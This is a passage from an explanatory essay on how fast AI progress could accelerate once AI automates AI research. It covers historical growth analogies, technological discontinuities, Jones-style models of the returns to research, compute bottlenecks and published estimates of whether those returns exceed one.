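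The data are a bigger problem. Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* traces Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 to 400 BCE to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. Garfinkel found that a one-off increase in growth around the Industrial Revolution fits the evidence at least as well as a long acceleration. The physicist Yakovenko refitted the population data up to 2023 and found the runaway pattern only from about 1700, which he attributes to industry and the mass use of fossil fuels.

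Christiano agreed with Garfinkel that the ancient data are too noisy to help, but replied that growth has clearly accelerated since 1500, where the data are better. He added that a model with three separate modes has more adjustable numbers, so it ought to fit better even if it is wrong. Roodman wrote in the comments on *Does economic history point toward a singularity* that growth in bursts can also run away if each burst is much faster than the last and arrives sooner.

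So at least three explanations fit, with very different implications for AI: a smooth acceleration, a series of distinct growth modes, and a single leap powered by fossil fuels. But the Industrial Revolution shows that growth can speed up enormously and stay faster for centuries, so a forecast of another large acceleration isn't absurd just because it is large.

### How often technologies jump ahead

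AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) is the most thorough attempt to find out how often a technology suddenly gets far ahead of its own trend. It measures each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. For example, if a record has been rising by 2 metres a year and then rises by 200 metres in five years, it has made 100 years of progress in five, which is a jump of 95 years.

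The researchers examined 38 trends in about 21 areas. Twenty trends had at least one jump equal to more than ten years' worth of progress at the earlier rate, and 15 had one equal to more than a hundred years' worth. Only ten events caused a jump of more than a hundred years that also clearly broke from an orderly trend.

The Eiffel Tower was about 10,000 years ahead of the trend in the height of the tallest structure. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead in energy per unit of weight, and the first transatlantic telegraph cable was about 2,000 years ahead in the speed of messages across the ocean. But the researchers found no jump of even ten years in the energy of particle accelerators, or in image recognition when the neural network AlexNet won a well-known contest in 2012.

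About a third of the trends AI Impacts studied had a large, clear jump, but its researchers deliberately chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so that figure overstates how common jumps are. Nuño Sempere's *A prior for technological discontinuities* looked at 50 technologies and found 12 with big jumps. Sempere guessed that about four of those, or 8 percent of the 50, would pass the AI Impacts test.

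Whether a technology counts as a sudden leap also depends heavily on the measure. Nuclear weapons were a vast leap in energy per kilogram, but AI Impacts found no clear leap in destruction per dollar. *The Curve of Capability* adds that the bomb dropped on Hiroshima killed between 90,000 and 166,000 people, while conventional firebombing killed over 100,000 in Tokyo in one night. The first bombs also took 130,000 workers and $2 billion to make.

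AI Impacts found jumps in 13 of 16 trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, but in only 2 of 6 that tracked how well a product did its main job. The samples are small, but they support Christiano's view that progress is smoother on whatever people are trying hardest to improve.

A fast takeoff can happen without a jump. Christiano expects world output to double over four years before it ever doubles in one. People usually call this a slow takeoff, but world output now takes roughly 20 to 25 years to double, so a one-year doubling would still produce in one year the growth that now takes decades. A jump also need not lead to a takeoff. The Eiffel Tower was a jump in building height, but it did not make the next tower any easier to design.

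Lasting changes in the rate of progress are a closer analogy. After a new family of superconductors appeared in the 1980s, the record temperature for superconductivity rose by 5.7 degrees a year, up from 0.41. After the printing press, the doubling time of European book production fell from 104 years to 43. These cases show that one discovery can speed up a whole field, though better superconductors did not make the physicists studying them more intelligent.

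### Chess and Go

Chess programs have improved steadily. Each doubling of computing power adds roughly the same number of rating points, and AI Impacts found no jump in the best program's rating between 1984 and 2018 that equalled more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate. Programs overtook the best human players during that period without a noticeable change in the trend.

Better software contributed a lot to progress in computer chess. Yudkowsky compares Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Kasparov in 1997, with the later program Deep Rybka 3. Deep Blue had a rating of about 2,700 and did 11.8 billion operations a second, while Rybka reached about 3,200 with 2.4 billion. With a 500-point rating lead, Rybka should score about 18 game points for every one that Deep Blue scores, while using a fifth of the computing power. The two ratings come from different pools of opponents, so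 the comparison is rough. Researchers have also used chess programs to estimate r, the returns to research effort.

Progress in Go was less steady. In the 1990s, some of the strongest programs relied on hand-written knowledge and gained nothing from a faster computer. In the 2000s, programmers began using Monte Carlo tree search, which judges a move by playing out many partly random games from it. After that, Go programs also gained a roughly constant amount of strength from each doubling of computing power. AlphaGo was then far stronger than earlier programs, and its successor AlphaGo Zero went from random play to far beyond any human in three days.

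AlphaGo Zero passed through the whole human range of Go skill in three days of training, so progress through the human range need not be as slow as it was in chess. But those three days came after decades of research on Go programs, and DeepMind could spend much more on computing than earlier Go programmers. AlphaGo Zero also didn't invent a better learning method as it improved, and its skill at Go did nothing to speed up research on Go programs.

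### Three comparisons, three answers

Forecasters often do better with an outside view, which means looking at how similar cases turned out instead of imagining the details of the new one. In psychology experiments, people who want to know when they'll finish their Christmas shopping do better to recall when they finished last year than to think through their plans. This works because one Christmas is much like another. With AI, it is far from obvious which past cases are similar:

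| AI as | What happened before | What it suggests for AI |
|---|---|---|
| A new species | Humans left chimpanzees behind within about 7 million of the 500 million years since early animals | A takeoff of about a year, with one winner |
| A new industry | Each of Hanson's growth modes was over a hundred times faster than the last | An economy that doubles every few weeks, with many firms sharing the gains |
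| New software | Chess programs improved steadily for decades | Steady progress and no takeoff |

The first answer comes from scaling evolution down to the history of AI. Seven million years is 1.4 percent of 500 million, and 1.4 percent of the roughly 70 years since AI research began is about one year. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* includes this calculation but calls it a forced comparison. The essay also offers two parodies, one in which AI will be slow because its metal case makes it like a turtle, and another in which it will be fast because it is dangerous, like a tiger.

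People call this the reference-class problem. Collecting more examples doesn't solve it, because someone who thinks AI is like a species won't be persuaded by more examples of chess programs. Yudkowsky answers that all these histories are true, so they must describe different things. Chess, for instance, shows how much extra computing power improves performance on a fixed task, and evolution shows what blind selection can do to a brain. He wants a model of the underlying causes that fits them all. Hanson objects that new theories are very easy to invent, and that people should test them on familiar things before applying them to something as remote as superintelligence.

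Past growth rates came from human researchers whose brains stayed the same, so they may not carry over to AI systems that do research and keep improving. But a causal model with no measurements in it can produce almost any takeoff speed, depending on its assumptions.

Analogies can at least give a rough starting probability. If about a tenth of technologies make large, clear jumps, it is reasonable to start with a low probability that AI will make one. Economic history is a reason not to set the probability of some kind of large acceleration close to zero. These starting probabilities should shift easily with new evidence. For example, if the probability of a jump is 10 percent, a single observation that is nine times as likely if AI will make a jump as if it won't would raise it to 50 percent. Good measurements of AI research could therefore soon outweigh the whole historical record.

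## The condition under which AI progress would sustain its own acceleration

Measurements of AI research can show how fast software is improving, but working out whether that improvement would sustain its own acceleration requires a model of how research effort turns into progress. Most of the recent work on takeoff uses a model from the economist Charles Jones, who in 1995 published a theory of growth in which new ideas get harder to find as technology advances.

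### An equation for producing ideas

Jones's equation is:

rate of progress = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, which for AI means software efficiency. R is research effort, such as the number of researchers, and δ is a constant that sets how productive they are.

The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much progress speeds up when more researchers work in parallel. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.6, progress is only about 1.5 times as fast, because some of them duplicate each other's work or spend time on coordination.

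The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Its effect is easiest to see in the growth rate, which comes from dividing both sides by A:

growth rate = δ × R^λ / A^β

Suppose β is 0.5 and the software becomes four times as efficient. The same researchers then achieve half their previous annual percentage improvement, because 4^0.5 is 2. If λ is 1, the company has to double its research staff to get back to the old growth rate. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives two examples of easy gains that AI researchers have already used up: deleting duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data.

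### When AI does the research

Now suppose that AI systems can do everything human researchers do, and that the number of chips stays fixed. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to A. The growth rate becomes:

growth rate = constant × A^λ / A^β = constant × A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, every improvement raises the growth rate, and progress accelerates. If λ is smaller than β, growth slows down. The returns to research effort are the ratio of the two:

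r = λ / β

Progress therefore accelerates if r is above 1. The same r is also the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once, which gives another way to see why 1 is the threshold. Take λ = 1, so that nobody duplicates anyone's work. Each doubling of efficiency then requires 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, but there are twice as many AI researchers to do it. Each doubling therefore takes this many times as long as the last:

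2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

At r = 1, the doubled workforce only offsets the doubled work. Yudkowsky's early argument assumes that every doubling requires the same amount of work, which makes r infinite.

If the first doubling takes six months, the later ones go like this:

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for ten doublings | Time for infinitely many |
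|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 times | 7 years | 27 years | no finite time |
| 1 | the same | 6 months | 5 years | no finite time |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 2 months | 3.1 years | 4.6 years |
| 2 | 0.71 times | 8 days | 19.8 months | 20.5 months |

If r is slightly above 1, progress is self-sustaining but not very fast. With r = 1.2, for example, progress accelerates, but ten doublings of efficiency, or about a thousandfold increase, still take about three years, compared with five at a constant pace.

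The starting speed can matter more than r. If the first doubling of software efficiency takes one week instead of six months, ten doublings take about a year even when r is only 0.7. Progress slows throughout that year, but the software still becomes a thousand times more efficient.

Duplicated work lowers λ, which reduces the acceleration. Each doubling takes 2^(λ(1/r − 1)) times as long as the last. With r = 2, that is 0.71 times as long when λ = 1 and 0.81 times as long when λ = 0.6.

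For any r above 1, the doubling times add up to a finite total, so the equation predicts infinite efficiency by a definite date. That can't happen, because producing an answer takes at least some computing. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, is not sure anyone in the field believes it would. Steady doubling describes the early growth of bacteria in a dish well, but fails once they run out of food. Similarly, an r above 1 could describe AI progress well for a while, and the practical question is how long.

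### Tasks that AI cannot do yet

So far we have assumed that AI does all of the research. Tadepalli's model instead divides research into many tasks, some of which AI can do and some of which only people can do. Better AI helps by raising both efficiency, which is how much work a chip does on the tasks AI can handle, and capability, which is the share of tasks AI can handle.

Efficiency alone would not sustain the acceleration, because of a bottleneck like the one in Thorstad's objection. If people still have to do a tenth of the tasks, and these tasks are all needed in fixed proportions, research can go at most ten times faster. Unless AI also learns to do the remaining tasks, growth slows as ideas get harder to find.

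Greater capability without greater efficiency also can't sustain acceleration, but for a different reason. Suppose a company has 100 human researchers, and its chips can do the work of another 1,000. If the AI learns to do new tasks without becoming more efficient, the company has to spread the same chips over more tasks, so the total can never exceed the work of 1,100 researchers. A workforce with a fixed upper limit can't keep growth going while ideas get harder to find, even if AI can do nearly every task.

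To state the condition exactly, Tadepalli assumes that a 1 percent rise in A raises efficiency by η percent and shrinks the share of human-only tasks by μ percent. Progress then keeps accelerating if both of these hold:

λη / β > 1

λμ / ((1 − σ)β) > 1

The first ratio is r for the tasks that AI can already do. In the second, σ (sigma) is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how easily extra work on one task makes up for too little work on another. In the example above, σ is 0. If σ is 0.5, research can be up to 100 times faster with the same remaining tenth, instead of 10 times, and the second condition is only half as demanding.

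The smaller ratio eventually determines growth, however large the other is. If the ratios are 1.5 and 0.8, progress ends up slowing just as it would with a single r of 0.8.

A fast takeoff might be over before the second condition made any difference, though. Tadepalli counts something as an intelligence explosion only if the acceleration never ends, but a fast takeoff doesn't require that. If human-only tasks began to hold research back when they were a thousandth of the total, research could by then be going up to a thousand times faster than with people alone.

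The model also assumes that people will always do some of the work. If AI took over the last task, only the first condition would remain. The model treats an AI that chose research directions better than any person as merely a more efficient worker at that one task, so it leaves out an explosion that comes from superhuman judgement about what to try.

### Experiments on a fixed number of chips

Tadepalli's chips only run AI researchers, but researchers also need chips for experiments. A company whose AI workforce grows a thousandfold on a fixed number of chips has far fewer chips per researcher. How much this slows progress depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. A well-designed small experiment may be able to replace a careless large one, or ideas about AI may be of little use until someone has tested them at full scale.

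Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily chips can replace researchers. Suppose researchers' pay doubles compared with the price of chips, and a company wants to do the same amount of research as cheaply as possible. With an elasticity of 2 it will use four times as many chips per researcher, with an elasticity of 1 twice as many, and with an elasticity of 0.5 about 1.4 times as many. With an elasticity of 0 it won't change the ratio, because each researcher needs a fixed number of chips.

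Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, put this elasticity into Jones's equation. Their formula gives the following amounts of effective research when labour grows and the chips for experiments do not, if the two have equal weight at the start:

| Elasticity of substitution | 100 times the labour | A million times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
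| 2 | 30 times | 250,000 times | no limit |
| 1 | 10 times | 1,000 times | no limit |
| 0.9 | 7.5 times | 88 times | 512 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times | 2 times |

With an elasticity above 1, the condition for acceleration stays as it was, with λ larger than β. At exactly 1, labour counts only in proportion to its share of the research process, so r becomes:

r = (labour's share × λ) / β

If labour's share is one half, the scarcity of chips halves r. For example, if λ = 1 and β = 0.6, r would be 1.67 without the scarcity and 0.83 with it.

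If the elasticity is below 1, extra labour eventually stops helping. Progress can then keep accelerating only if β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible, because in that case human researchers could have produced an explosion without AI.

An elasticity below 1 is a serious objection to endless acceleration, but whether it prevents a fast takeoff depends on how far below 1 it is. Values of 0.5 and 0.9 look almost the same in a list of conditions for a singularity, but their effects would be very different. At 0.5, adding AI labour can at most double effective research, whereas at 0.9, a million times the labour raises it 88-fold.

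Whitfill and Wu also consider a version in which the scarce input is experiments close to the size of the largest models. Suppose a company has enough research chips for five full-size training runs a year. If its software becomes a hundred times more efficient, each run produces a much better model, but the company can still do only five runs. The limit on full-size runs matters because some methods that work well in small models fail in large ones.

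AI researchers could get around the limit by learning to predict the results of large experiments from small ones. If they can learn as much from an experiment a thousandth of the size, they can run 5,000 a year instead of five. But that is a one-time gain, and to stay ahead of the bottleneck they would have to keep learning from ever smaller experiments. The choice between the two versions matters because Whitfill and Wu's estimates of the elasticity fall on opposite sides of 1 depending on which version they use.

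### The time one round takes

An improvement speeds up research only after the company has built it into a working system. Ord calls the time that one cycle of improvement takes the generation time. It depends on the kind of improvement. An AI can rewrite some of the code around a model in seconds, but training a new model takes months, and developing a new generation of chip-making machinery can take decades.

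Training time is the obvious obstacle to a software explosion. A company can't release a better model every nine days if each one takes three months to train. But it can use some of its efficiency gains to shorten training instead of improving the model. Cutting training from three months to nine days, a tenfold reduction, would use up a little more than three doublings of efficiency.

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) include a variant of their model in which the company uses one doubling of efficiency to halve the training time whenever the pace of progress doubles. If doubling the pace would otherwise have taken five doublings of efficiency, it now takes six. This changes their forecasts by at most two percentage points, partly because training runs can get longer again when progress later slows down.

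Ord's more basic objection is that smooth equations like Jones's ignore generation time, because they assume every tiny improvement immediately helps with the next. Suppose instead that each round takes six months and squares the software's efficiency, from 2 to 4 to 16 to 256. After five years, or ten rounds, the efficiency is a number with 309 digits. That is still finite, whereas the corresponding smooth equation would reach infinity.

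Progress can reach infinity by a certain date only if infinitely many rounds fit in before it. Ord proves that progress does so exactly when the lengths of the rounds add up to a finite total and the improvements add up to an infinite one. Rounds of 1 year, ½ year, ¼ year and so on add up to two years, so even a modest fixed improvement in each would be enough. Rounds of 1 year, ½ year, ⅓ year, ¼ year and so on also keep getting shorter, but their total grows without limit, so no improvement per round is large enough to reach infinity by a definite date.

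It seems very unlikely that anyone could cut the generation time to zero, so Ord expects an explosion to go through phases. Growth would speed up while AI shortened the generation time, become steadily exponential once that time was about as short as it could get, and level off as the software approached its limits.

This is a good argument against a literal singularity, but steady exponential growth can still be very fast. If each round takes at least a week and improves efficiency by 20 percent, efficiency can still double about every four weeks and rise more than ten-thousandfold in a year.

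Some measures of AI could reach infinity without anything remarkable happening. If a program makes one mistake an hour, then one a day, then none, the average time between its mistakes has become infinite. Ord warns that the time horizon, the length of task an AI can complete at a given success rate, behaves somewhat like this. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task tested, but the AI might still lack other human abilities.

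### How large an explosion could get

Davidson and Houlden try to work out how much progress an explosion would produce before it fizzled out. They start at the point where AI can replace every researcher at a company with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. The number of chips stays fixed from then on, and they set the elasticity between labour and chips to exactly 1. They then run their equations many times with different values for four inputs:

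| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| r at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Room left for improvement, in years of progress at the recent pace | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| λ × labour's share | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The initial speed-up is much smaller than the 900-fold increase in labour because copies duplicate each other's work and compete for chips. A simple calculation with middling values for both effects gives a speed-up of about 15. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower middle estimate for the speed-up, partly because less capable AI would already have made some of the easiest improvements.

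The model represents the physical limits of software by making r fall by the same amount with every doubling, until it reaches 0 at the ceiling. Progress accelerates only while r is above 1, so an explosion that starts with r = 1.2 accelerates for the first sixth of the doublings to the ceiling, and one that starts with r = 2 accelerates for the first half.

The height of the ceiling is mostly guesswork. Davidson and Houlden assume that it takes about 10²⁸ arithmetic operations to train the AI they start from. They estimate that 30 years of human learning takes the equivalent of about 10²⁴, which suggests room for a ten-thousandfold improvement just to match human learning. They think methods better than the brain's could add a further factor of 10⁴ to 10¹⁰, partly because the brain gets very little data for its size and even an expert spends much of life learning things unrelated to work.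 Progress could also stop well below any such ceiling. One of Ord's examples is a shortage of training data on subjects people find hard to put into words.

The results, as probabilities, are:

| Progress at the recent pace | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years | about 20% | about 10% |

Three years is roughly the time between GPT-2 and the first ChatGPT. Davidson and Houlden rule out thirty years of progress in one year unless someone discovers a radically new approach to AI. In a variant where AI gradually takes over research, the chance of ten years of progress in one year rises to about 30 percent, probably because the variant starts earlier, with a higher r and more room for improvement.

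In the middle case, where every input takes its middle value, very little of the speed comes from acceleration. The first doubling takes about 11 days. Progress then speeds up by only about 16 percent over less than three months before it starts to slow down. The software still doubles about 26 times in the first year, compared with four times a year before. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent AI progress to software, so this equals a little over three years of overall progress at the recent pace.

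The feedback still matters in this case, mainly because it prevents a slowdown. If better software did not add to the AI workforce, the same inputs would give about 10 doublings in the first year instead of 26. The takeoff is fast because of the initial eightfold jump, which is an assumption of the model. Someone who doubts that jump has good reason to doubt the forecast, even if r is above 1.

Readers also objected to the narrow range for the ceiling. In the LessWrong discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a co-author agreed that the true uncertainty is far wider than the simulation's range, and that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely. It would presumably make very small ones more likely too.

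### Assumptions that nobody has tested

Some of the simplifications bias the forecast in a known direction. Davidson and Houlden keep the number of chips fixed, which lowers their forecast, since companies would probably keep buying more. They also assume that nobody ever pauses to work out what the new systems do or whether they are safe or legal, which raises it.

Other assumptions could be wrong, but it is hard to tell in which direction. Jones's equation keeps λ and β constant however far technology advances. Davidson and Houlden let r fall, but they assume it falls linearly and say this could easily be wrong in either direction. Assuming a constant elasticity of substitution is just as uncertain. No research field has ever had its workforce grow 900-fold within a few years while its equipment stayed the same, so an elasticity estimated from ordinary hiring may not apply.

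Models that include gains in AI ability also need a way to compare them with increases in the number of copies. Davidson and Houlden count a gain in ability as one doubling of software if it speeds up research as much as doubling the number of copies would. The size of the gain required is partly a guess, and the value of r depends on it. Many other models avoid this problem by considering only efficiency. Ord points out that these models describe a "labour explosion", in which the AI researchers become more numerous but no more intelligent. He regards this as something like a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent.

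In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) argue that models of this kind are misspecified and rest on weak data, and that the best remedy is to run experiments designed for the purpose.

Ord concludes that even excellent data from a limited period can neither confirm an explosion nor rule one out unless one assumes a particular equation. Suppose AI software improves by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after. Under Jones's equation, growth that keeps speeding up must be heading for infinity on a definite date. But the same three numbers also fit a curve that grows ever faster without ever reaching infinity, or a burst that ends in the fourth month. Ord still considers an r above 1, or a change in r over time, to be some evidence for an explosion. Ord also suggests that governments could require AI companies to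 report their generation times, which would show how much further the loop can shorten.

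## Estimates of the returns to AI research

To estimate r, researchers usually take a period of fairly steady progress and divide the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research input. For the leading AI companies, Tadepalli gets:

r = 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

These continuous annual growth rates mean that AI software became about 2.5 times as efficient each year while the companies' staff grew about 2.4-fold. Efficiency doubled 1.33 times a year and staff 1.24 times, so efficiency doubled 1.07 times for each doubling of staff.

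An r of 1.07 is just above the threshold of 1, but the evidence for both growth rates is too weak to show whether the true value is above 1.

### How fast efficiency has grown

Tadepalli's 0.92 is a weighted average of four measures. The last column shows what r would be if each measure were the only one:

| What the measure tracks | Efficiency gain per year | Weight | r on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
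| Computing needed to run a model that reaches a fixed score on graduate-level science questions | 3.2 times | 1/2 | 1.36 |
| Computing needed to train a language model to a fixed performance, 2012–2023 | 2.7 times | 1/6 | 1.15 |
| Computing needed to reach a fixed performance at classifying images | 2.5 times | 1/6 | 1.07 |
| Gains in training language models that are the same at every scale, 2012–2023 | 1.1 times | 1/6 | 0.10 |

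The cost of running a model gets half the weight because it determines how many AI researchers a company can run on its chips, but it has the shortest record of the measures. The estimate is based on the prices of a small number of openly available models between April 2024 and November 2025, corrected for cheaper hardware. Its 90 percent interval is 1.5 to 6.8 times a year.

Whether r is above 1 depends on how the measures are weighted. If all four measures counted equally, r would be 0.92. If Tadepalli dropped the fourth measure and split its weight between the other two training measures, r would be 1.24. I don't see a strong reason to prefer one set of weights to the others.

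### Whose research counts

The growth of research input is just as debatable. Tadepalli measures it by the number of staff at leading AI companies, which has grown about 2.4-fold a year since ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Research and engineering staff across the whole sector grew by only about 23 percent a year, which would make r roughly 4.

The companies also bought many more chips for experiments, and some of the progress came from those chips. If research input includes them, it has grown at a rate of about 1.15 a year instead of 0.86, and r falls to 0.80. A software intelligence explosion would have to happen without any growth in chips, so attributing all past progress to people makes such an explosion look more likely than it is.

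The two growth rates also come from different periods. Tadepalli compares staff growth since 2022 with efficiency data that start in 2024 for one measure and in 2012 for others. This mismatch matters because AI companies hired much faster after 2022 than before.

### What other estimates have found

Tadepalli's result falls within the range of earlier estimates:

| Estimate | Field | Central value of r | Range |
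|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several areas of software | none given | 1–4 |
| Tadepalli | AI at leading companies | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

The ranges are not directly comparable, because Ho and Whitfill give 90 percent intervals and Tadepalli gives a 95 percent interval. Davidson and Houlden used the range of 0.4 to 3.6 as an input to the simulation described earlier. Tadepalli calculated the chess range from a published standard error.

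In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) compared the pace of software progress in several areas of machine learning and computer science with the growth in the number of human researchers. They concluded that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, so automated research would probably speed itself up.

Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who had published in a field. This misses engineers who never publish and people in neighbouring fields. For example, computer vision researchers borrowed the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, from language researchers. As Chan and colleagues point out, such omissions distort r only if the missing group has grown at a different rate from the counted group. They could make r too high or too low.

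The chess estimate has the narrowest range and the only central value below 1. Its advantage is that everyone agrees on what counts as a better chess program. But programmers have been improving these programs for decades, so they may have used up more of the easy gains than AI researchers have.

Most of the central values are above 1, but they are far from independent. Three of the six rows use computer vision data, and Tadepalli takes one of the staff growth figures from Ho and Whitfill. An error in a shared source would affect several rows.

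Chan and colleagues add that the true r could be higher, because most of the estimates leave out the large gains from post-training and from better software tools for using a model.

### Falling research productivity

Critics of the intelligence explosion often cite *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), in which the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that industries from farming to computer chips had needed more and more research to keep progressing at the same rate.

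This is good evidence that ideas get harder to find, but it doesn't show that r is below 1. Suppose a technology's performance doubles every two years, while the research effort behind it doubles every ten. Research productivity is falling, since the same percentage improvement takes twice as much effort as it did a decade earlier. Yet performance doubles five times for each doubling of effort, so r is 5.

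Bloom and colleagues also measured research by spending, which covers equipment as well as people. An r calculated from their data would therefore be too high for a case where only labour grows.

### How fast these values would make progress

Chan and colleagues use Ho and Whitfill's results to estimate how quickly AI progress would accelerate after full automation. Averaging the results for three fields gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, and so an r of about 1.4. If nothing else slowed it, the pace of AI progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half.

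A λ of 1.40 is suspiciously high. Doubling the number of researchers would make progress about 2.6 times as fast, even though duplicated work should keep λ at 1 or below. With the same r, the tenfold rise would take about two years if λ were 1 and about three if it were 0.6.

All of these times are based on the first doubling of efficiency taking four and a half months, as it has recently. They would be shorter if automation suddenly increased the amount of research, and longer if r fell along the way.

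### Progress that came from building bigger models

The fourth measure in Tadepalli's average comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) by Hans Gundlach and colleagues. They retrained older kinds of language model with and without particular innovations, then extrapolated the results to the amounts of compute that leading companies use. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023.

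Changes whose benefits depend on scale, such as the switch to the transformer, made training 2,700 times as efficient. The transformer saves a lot of compute in large models but little in small ones. All other changes together made training only about 2.6 times as efficient over eleven years.

Much of what looks like progress in algorithms therefore also required more chips, which a software intelligence explosion would not have. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, illustrate the worst case with a formula in which A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the compute for training:

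capability = min(A, T) × T

If T is 100 and A is 50, capability is 5,000. Doubling A raises capability to 10,000, where it stays until someone adds chips, however much the algorithms improve.

Cunningham and colleagues also offer a more hopeful explanation of the same data. Companies expected to have more chips every year, so their researchers looked for methods that work well in large models. If the supply of chips stopped growing, these researchers would have reason to look for methods that make better use of existing chips, as many university researchers already do.

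A company that stopped adding chips today would still have an enormous number of them, and a new method would only have to work at that scale. So the r of 0.10 in the table is probably much too low for a leading company, even if 1.07 is too high.

### Whether researchers can replace chips

How much extra researchers can achieve without extra chips depends on the elasticity of substitution between the two.

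Whitfill and Wu estimated this elasticity from how research compute per employee changed at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, as wages rose and compute got cheaper. Their estimate was 2.58, which means that companies can quite easily replace employees with compute or compute with employees. When they instead measured compute by the number of experiments it could run at the scale of the largest models, the estimate was −0.10. An elasticity can't be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

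The same history can give both answers, as an invented example shows. Suppose that wages double, the price of compute falls to a tenth, and companies respond by using 400 times as much compute per researcher. The price of a researcher relative to compute has risen 20-fold. Since 400 is the square of 20, the elasticity of substitution is 2.

If the largest models also grew 400-fold over the same period, a full-size experiment would cost 40 times as much as before, or 20 times as much relative to a researcher. Companies would still run the same number of full-size experiments per researcher despite this 20-fold change in relative price, so the elasticity would be 0.

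The answer therefore depends on whether researchers need experiments close to full size, and the data can't settle that. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year, a ratio taken from a news report about OpenAI in 2024.

This assumption is a serious problem for the second result. If research compute is always a third of training compute, the number of full-size experiments never changes, so its effect can't be estimated. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the estimate "could be badly wrong". The ratio is also in doubt. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs, and the rest to experiments.

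Even an elasticity of 1 would make an explosion much harder, because r is then multiplied by labour's share of research. Tadepalli cites a calculation in which compute accounts for about two-thirds of research spending, which leaves about one-third for labour. Multiplying the r estimate of 0.80, which counts chips as an input, by that third gives an r of about 0.27 when the chips stay fixed.

### Tadepalli's simulation

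The second condition in Tadepalli's model is that the share of research tasks only people can do must shrink fast enough. To estimate how fast it is shrinking, Tadepalli uses time horizons, which have doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and attributes 46 percent of that growth to better software. Data on how long tasks take people suggest that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60 percent of the remaining human work. The resulting ratio is 3.45, well above the required 1.

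The 60 percent figure depends on only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours. The longest took 18.5 hours, while real research projects can last for months. When Tadepalli includes tasks that took between one and four hours, the same method gives about 30 percent, which would lower the ratio to about 1.4.

To see how much all this uncertainty matters, Tadepalli picked random values for the six inputs from their plausible ranges and repeated this 200,000 times:

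| Result | Share of the simulations |
|---|---|
| Both conditions hold, so there is an explosion | 49% |
| Efficiency grows too slowly, but automation is fast enough | 37% |
| Automation is too slow, but efficiency grows fast enough | 7% |
| Both are too slow | 7% |

The 49 percent figure is the share of simulations in which an intelligence explosion happens, given ranges that Tadepalli chose to cover the published evidence. Tadepalli warns that it is not the probability of an explosion. Weighting the four measures of efficiency differently would change the figure. The model also leaves out the chips that researchers need for experiments, and including them would presumably lower the figure.

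The simulation is more useful for showing which unknown matters most. Knowing the growth rate of efficiency would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome, while knowing all five other inputs would remove 24 percent. The rest comes from how the inputs combine. An explosion occurred in 85 percent of the fifth of simulations with the fastest efficiency growth, and in none of the fifth with the slowest.

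### How strong the loop is today

Most estimates of r are about what would happen after AI takes over all of the research. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop could sustain an acceleration now, while people still do much of the work. They measure AI ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale, and multiply three numbers:

loop strength = r × (growth in research effort per index point) × (index points per unit of efficiency growth)

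Progress keeps accelerating if the result is above 1. The estimate uses an r of 1 because efficiency and research input both seem to have roughly tripled each year. The third number is about 6.5, which means that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. The loop sustains itself if each point raises research effort by about 15 percent, since 4.5 increases of that size roughly double it.

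The middle number is the least certain. In a survey, Anthropic's engineers said that AI made them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues spread this over the 16 points that Anthropic's models had gained since February 2025, when AI had no clear benefit for programmers:

4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09

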